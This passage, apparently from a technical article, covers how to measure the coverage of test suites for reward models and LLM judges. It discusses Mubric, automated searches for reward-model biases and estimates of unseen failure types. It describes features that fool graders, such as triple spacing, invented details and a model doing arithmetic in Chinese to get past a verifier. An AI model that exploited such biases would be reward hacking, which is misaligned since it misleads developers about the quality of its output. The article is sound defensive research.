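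The rows are more informative than the average. Training on other faults clearly helps the reward model detect missing content and contradictions. With 200 pairs, the 6-point gain for changed numbers could be due to chance. There is no sign of transfer to invented details, such as a platform number that the question never gave, so a high score on the other three families is not evidence that the reward model can detect them. The developer should also check false alarms for all six versions, in case training has only made the reward model give edited text lower scores.

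The held-out families have to differ in kind from the training families. If "changed number" is in training and the held-out family is "changed date", the result will look like transfer even though the grader was trained on the same edit. Joshi and He's broad category of phrase replacement shows how easily families overlap. It helps to group operators by what the grader has to detect, and to use a different model to write the held-out edits so that traces of one rewriter don't appear in both sets.

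Most of the work is training, which takes six runs for four families, or 18 if the developer does each run three times to measure random variation. Testing an LLM judge takes much less work, because the developer only has to leave one family's examples out of the prompt. The final grader can still learn from all four families. Its 93% then applies to kinds of fault it has seen examples of, so the 68% is a better guide to how it will handle a new kind.

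## How can you tell which kinds of failure a suite misses?

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a grader can fail, so a tester can only estimate a suite's coverage. The tester can build the suite from faults in real answers, search the grader for failures that nobody has listed, and use statistical methods from ecology to estimate how many kinds of failure remain unseen.

| Approach | Evidence it uses | What it can miss |
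|---|---|---|
| Derive operators from real faults | Answers already labelled as worse | Faults that the labels overlooked |
| Search for unlisted failures | The grader's scores on many generated answers | Features that the search's models never write or propose |
| Estimate the unseen share | How often each type occurs in a random sample | Which faults the unseen ones are |

### Why a count of types is not coverage

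FBI has 22 types of fault, and SANE wrote 108 suitable recipes, compared with seven in a fixed library. These counts are weak evidence of coverage, because a tester could raise either one by splitting "wrong number" into "wrong date" and "wrong price" without testing anything new. CheckList's grid makes empty cells easy to spot, but only in rows that somebody thought to include.

Types of fault also differ in frequency and harm. The table shows invented figures for a travel assistant.

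| Fault | Share of faults | Harm of one fault | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arrival time | 50% | 5 | 63% |
| Misspelt station name | 30% | 1 | 8% |
| Needless apology | 15% | 1 | 4% |
| Directions to the wrong station | 5% | 20 | 25% |

A suite that tests for misspellings and apologies covers half the types and 45% of the faults, but only 11% of the harm. If $f_t$ is the frequency of type $t$ and $h_t$ is its harm, a more useful measure is:

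$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{t \text{ in suite}} f_t h_t}{\sum_{\text{all } t} f_t h_t}$$

The total number of failure types is hard to know because it includes types that nobody has found. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that the number of categories in a published error taxonomy doesn't help much, because it doesn't show whether the researchers were still finding new categories when they stopped. Counting the types in larger and larger subsamples would show that.

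### Operators from real faults

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the operators in *Mubric* from defects in real answers. They took 1,000 random tasks from a public dataset in which each task has a preferred answer and a worse one. A language model, told which answer was preferred, listed each concrete defect in the worse one. It then grouped defects that the same kind of edit could produce. For example, a maths answer and a program may both apply a concept where it isn't valid, so one instruction can plant the fault in either. This gave 201 operators, each with an instruction for making the edit and a condition for when to use it.

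Mubric uses these operators to repair rubrics:

1. One model writes a rubric for a new task, and another writes a reference answer.
2. A model chooses operators that suit the task and applies each one separately to the reference answer.
3. A model checks that each edit planted its fault and made the answer worse.
4. The judge scores all the answers with the rubric. A fault counts as detected if it lowers the total by at least 8 points out of 100, or any single criterion by at least 2 points out of 4.
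5. A model revises the rubric to cover the undetected faults. Mubric keeps the revision only if the rubric then penalizes those faults more.

One task asked for a tahini recipe, and the faulty answer claimed that toasting sesame seeds removes all their natural oils. The original rubric checked the ingredients and the steps, and the faulty answer and the reference answer both scored 100. After the revision added a criterion about false claims, the faulty answer scored 87.5 and the reference answer still scored 100.

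A judge can miss a fault even when the rubric has a criterion for it. In another task, the rubric required consistent arithmetic, but the judge awarded full marks to an answer that gave 130 × 60 as 78,000. The judge caught the error once the criterion explicitly mentioned intermediate calculations.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on 703 ordinary preference pairs from RubricBench and RM-Bench, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judges. Mubric's rubrics identified the preferred answer 57.27% of the time. The best of six competing methods, from *Many Voices, One Reward*, scored 49.78%. Guessing would score 50%, but one method scored only 33.84%, presumably because ties count as errors. If so, some of Mubric's gain may come from breaking ties.

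The gain is also uneven. RM-Bench's chat tasks made up 18% of the comparisons but accounted for about 60% of Mubric's lead over its closest rival. On the other comparisons, the lead averaged about 3.6 points.

The most relevant evidence for coverage comes from a Gemini-only ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, with no revision | 47.94% |
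| Revised without planted faults | 45.38% |
| Revised with operators invented for each task | 44.24% |
| Revised with the 201 operators from real faults | 51.78% |

Operators that a model made up for each task made the rubrics worse, while operators from real faults improved them. This supports starting from real faults, although the improvement over the original rubric amounts to only 27 tasks with one judge.

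The number of operators in a category is also a poor guide to how often they are selected. Logical correctness accounts for 43 of the 201 operators, or 21%, but for 70% of the operators that Mubric selected on coding tasks.

Mubric's model looked for defects only in the answer labelled worse, so a confident falsehood in the preferred answer would never become an operator. Mubric also has no invariance pairs, so a revised rubric could pass the retest just by marking down more answers. The separate test on preference pairs gives some protection against this.

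*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) measures how well a taxonomy covers model errors by trying to assign sampled errors to its categories. A tester can check any finished suite in a similar way, by trying to assign new faults to the suite's types. If 94 of 100 new faults fit one of the types, the suite covers roughly 94% of the faults from that source. But the types have to be fairly specific, because a category like "incorrect content" will fit almost anything.

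### Searching for unlisted failures

A collection of past faults leaves out the ones that nobody noticed. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an automated search for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best RM-Bench scores in the earlier table.

The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and questions about made-up events, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another model then read the scored answers and proposed features that seemed to go with high rewards. Its instructions didn't mention reward model biases, because mentioning them might have led it to repeat the well-known ones.

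The search began with 64 candidate features per topic and refined them over five rounds. In each round, a model rewrote answers to add each feature, then the reward model and an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) evaluated the rewritten answers. The search kept the candidates that best combined a high reward with an unfavorable judgment from the LLM judge. After the first round, a model also proposed four variations on each remaining candidate.

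One of its discoveries was that the reward model often prefers text with three spaces between words. The search got there indirectly:

| Candidate feature | Average change in reward | Judge's preference for it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search started from a single typing error in one of the sampled answers. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with the first two features, so a search that tested only the initial ideas would have found nothing here. A person listing operators would be unlikely to think of triple spaces either.

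The search ended with 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They had passed a check on held-out prompts with three rewriting models, and the researchers had removed duplicates and harmless features by hand. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were both significantly favored by the reward model and significantly disfavored by the judge. The 17 included ending with "Hope this helps!", pretending to have run a search, and adding an unsourced quotation from an official.

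The quotation candidate led Wang and colleagues to write a broader one by hand: adding specific false details about an event that never happened. This raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with false details only 15.6% of the time. Invented details are a much more serious fault than odd spacing. The search had found only a special case of this fault, so a tester who copied its 17 descriptions into a suite would have missed the general problem.

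Refining the candidates over several rounds seems to help. With a budget of 320 candidates per topic, five rounds gave the best results and a single round gave the worst. The researchers ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence.

He and colleagues used a different automated method on another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They identified six possible weaknesses from 50 pairs of answers, then used those weaknesses to create training data that made three reward models more robust.

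### Planting biases to test the search

The search found no biases in 13 topics, either because there were none or because it missed them. To learn which was more likely, Wang and colleagues planted biases of their own to estimate the search's recall, the share of real biases it finds.

They used three features that a program can detect: an opening word like "Sure", section headers, and lists. Whenever an answer had the chosen feature, they added a bonus to the reward and subtracted the same amount from a second score that stood in for the judge's opinion. They also added random noise to both scores. Then they checked whether the model that proposes candidates named the planted feature.

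The model could often do so even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. It did best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many didn't. If no answer has a feature, the model can't detect it, so the first step can't find faults that the six answering models never produce. Later variations may find some of them.

The experiment covered only this first step, with ten trials per setting. Eight successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and widespread biases, which is reasonable, but they could easily have missed rare ones.

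In principle, recall on planted faults also gives an estimate of the total number of natural faults. If a search finds 12 natural faults and 8 of 10 planted ones, the estimate is 12/0.8 = 15 natural faults. This assumes natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but testers can plant only faults they can think of, so the real total is probably higher.

### Using the reward model against itself

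Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for wrongly scored answers without describing any features first. To find bad answers with high rewards, they start with a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each step, they take its most likely next tokens and choose the token $v$ with the highest value of:

$$r(x, y_{<i}v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

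Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $r$ is the reward and $\pi^-$ is the policy trained on reversed preferences. The first term steers the answer towards a high reward. The second keeps it fluent and typical of that policy, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the finished answer outscores the good answer to the same prompt, the search has found a failure. A similar search with an ordinary policy looks for good answers with low rewards.

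Pathmanathan and Huang compared this with random edits and with rewrites based on a list of attributes. All three methods could find bad answers that scored too high, but the two simpler ones did poorly at finding good answers that scored too low. The good answers that a reward model undervalues apparently vary from model to model, so a fixed list of edits is a poor way to find them.

They then ran the search on the 5% of training pairs they expected to influence the reward model most, added the failures to the training data with correct labels, and retrained the model. Robustness to edits such as padding, repetition and misspelling improved by an average of 35% to 45%. In the earlier results for one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops could be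 due to chance.

The method produces examples of failures but doesn't explain them. To measure coverage, someone still has to sort the failures into types and check which types the suite already tests.

### Estimating what remains unseen

A search for failures doesn't show when it is safe to stop. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a forest, because any sample misses some rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to software testing, treating each test input as a caught animal and each bug or path through the program as a species.

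Suppose a tester takes a random sample of a policy's answers, and people find 200 faults in them that the grader missed. The faults fall into 30 types. Twelve types occur once, six occur twice, and the other twelve account for the remaining 176 faults. With $n$ faults and $f_1$ types seen once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next fault is of a new type is:

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

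To see why, suppose the 200 faults came in random order. The last one would be of a new type only if no other fault shared its type, which is true of 12 of the 200, or 6%. A suite with good pairs for all 30 types would therefore cover about 94% of the faults that the grader misses in these answers.

The Chao1 estimate gives a minimum for the number of types. If $S$ is the number of types seen and $f_2$ is the number seen twice:

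$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 30 + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 6} = 42$$

If many types have been seen once and few have been seen twice, there are probably many more that haven't been seen at all. The formula is about right if the rare types are equally common. If some are much rarer than others, the true number is higher, so 42 is a minimum. With at least 42 types, the suite would cover at most about 71% of them, even though it covers about 94% of the faults.

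Both estimates are rough. The usual formulas give a 95% interval of about 1% to 11% for the chance of a new type, and 33 to 75 for the number of types.

A related method, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new types further sampling would reveal. For 50 more faults, a quarter of the original sample size, it predicts about $12 \times 0.25 - 6 \times 0.25^2 \approx 2.6$ new types, ignoring some small terms. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimate can become unstable once the new sample is larger than the original.

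### What the estimates assume

The faults have to be a random sample from the answers that matter. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, explain that the same formula estimates the chance that an automatic tool will hit a new bug if the tool generates the inputs, or the chance that a user will if the reports come from users. A pair suite can't serve as the sample, because the tester decided how many pairs of each type to include.

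An automated search isn't a random sample either, since each round builds on the last, but this may not bias the estimates much. Böhme tested them on AFL, a tool that also adapts its inputs to what it has already found. Over a combined 8.2 months of testing on six programs, the estimates had fairly low bias, and the bias shrank as the number of inputs grew.

The results also depend on how finely the tester divides faults into types. Suppose one of the 30 types was "wrong number", with ten faults, and the tester splits it into ten types with one fault each. The chance of a new type rises from 6% to 11%, and the minimum number of types rises from 42 to 79, although the faults are the same. The tester should therefore settle the definitions before counting.

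People also have to recognize a fault before they can count it. If both the grader and the annotators miss a false claim, it never enters the sample. The 6% also counts all faults equally, however harmful they are, so it could include something rare and disastrous.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe the share of types seen only once as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate was below the true figure in 43% of samples.

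A tester who checks the estimate repeatedly and stops as soon as it drops below 5% may have stopped when it happened to be low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it. The paper tries the bound on records of AI coding agents.

No published study appears to have applied these estimates to the faults of graders. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They look for short instructions that improve a prompt, including prompts for judging text, and use a version of Chao1 to estimate how many useful instructions they haven't found. They warn that the estimate covers only what their own sampling methods could find, and that an unseen instruction might have an unexpectedly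 large effect. Both warnings would also apply to graders. Mubric's 1,000 random pairs could support a first estimate for defects in answers, if Yang and colleagues counted how often each defect occurred.

### Do single faults stand in for combined ones?

Most suites plant one fault at a time, but a bad answer often has several. For programs, tests that catch single faults also tend to catch combinations of them (the coupling effect described earlier), but this may not hold for graders.

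Two faults in an answer can easily cancel each other out, though two bugs in a program rarely do. This can happen when a judge looks only for contradictions between the working and the final line.

| Time in the working | Time in the final line | Planted faults | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:45 | 15:45 | none | pass |
| 15:45 | 15:35 | one | fail |
| 15:35 | 15:45 | one | fail |
| 15:35 | 15:35 | two | pass |

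This judge catches each fault alone and misses the two together. A suite of single edits would give it a perfect score. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the margins for the separate faults and $m_{AB}$ is the margin for both, the interaction is:

$$m_{AB} - (m_A + m_B)$$

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the interaction here is 0 − (1 + 1) = −2. Testing single edits can't detect it, but can detect simpler failures in which the effects add up. If a wrong time lowers the score by 1.7 points and a longer explanation raises it by 2.0, the longer wrong answer scores 0.3 higher than the correct one, and an invariance pair for length would have detected the length bonus.

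Testing every combination is impractical, because 201 operators make 20,100 pairs. It makes sense to start with faults that support each other, such as a wrong figure and the working that leads to it, and faults combined with a style the grader is known to favour.

Planted faults also have to stand in for natural ones. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) argues that mutants are worth catching only if they are coupled to real bugs. Researchers can check for this coupling directly. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) counts a mutant as coupled to a real bug if every test that kills the mutant also reveals the bug. A similar check for graders would test whether, across many graders, those that catch a planted fault also catch natural faults of the same type. When Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, they found that planted factual errors were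 easier for reward models than natural ones, so the link is probably imperfect.

### Faults that appear only after optimization

Estimates made before training can fail badly afterwards, because optimizing against a grader makes the answers it misjudges more common. Suppose 0.1% of a policy's answers contain a fault that the grader scores above everything else. A random sample of 200 answers has only an 18% chance of including one. But if a developer has the grader choose the best of 1,000 answers, the chosen answer will have the fault 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further by making such answers more frequent and then building on them. For example, in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese to get past a verifier, a failure few testers would have listed in advance.

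Li and colleagues can adjust their bound for a known change in the mix of tasks. This adjustment doesn't solve the problem here, because the answers also change, in a direction that depends on the grader's faults.

Repairing a grader can also expose new faults. In software, users can't reach some bugs until developers fix the bugs in front of them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their bound allows for these hidden bugs, because no more users can reach a hidden bug than reach the one in front of it. This works while the bug in front is undiscovered. But if half of all users run into a known sign-in bug and developers fix it, up to half could then run into another bug behind it, and developers could not have predicted this from the earlier count of rare bugs. A policy whose usual exploit stops working can likewise run into another, except that training actively pushes it towards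 the next one.

A policy has to produce the rewarded text before it can learn a bias, so it may never learn some of the biases that Wang and colleagues found. Triple spacing may be one of these, but invented details are already common in models' answers.

Developers can find out which faults a policy learns by briefly training it against the grader. At several points during training, they take a random sample of the policy's answers, have people look for faults the grader missed, and sort those faults into types. Any type missing from the suite becomes a new operator. If the share of types seen only once keeps rising in samples of the same size, the policy is probably finding new kinds of failure faster than the suite is covering them. The highest-scoring answers are worth checking separately because exploits should show up there first, but they shouldn't go into the estimate because they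 aren't a random sample.
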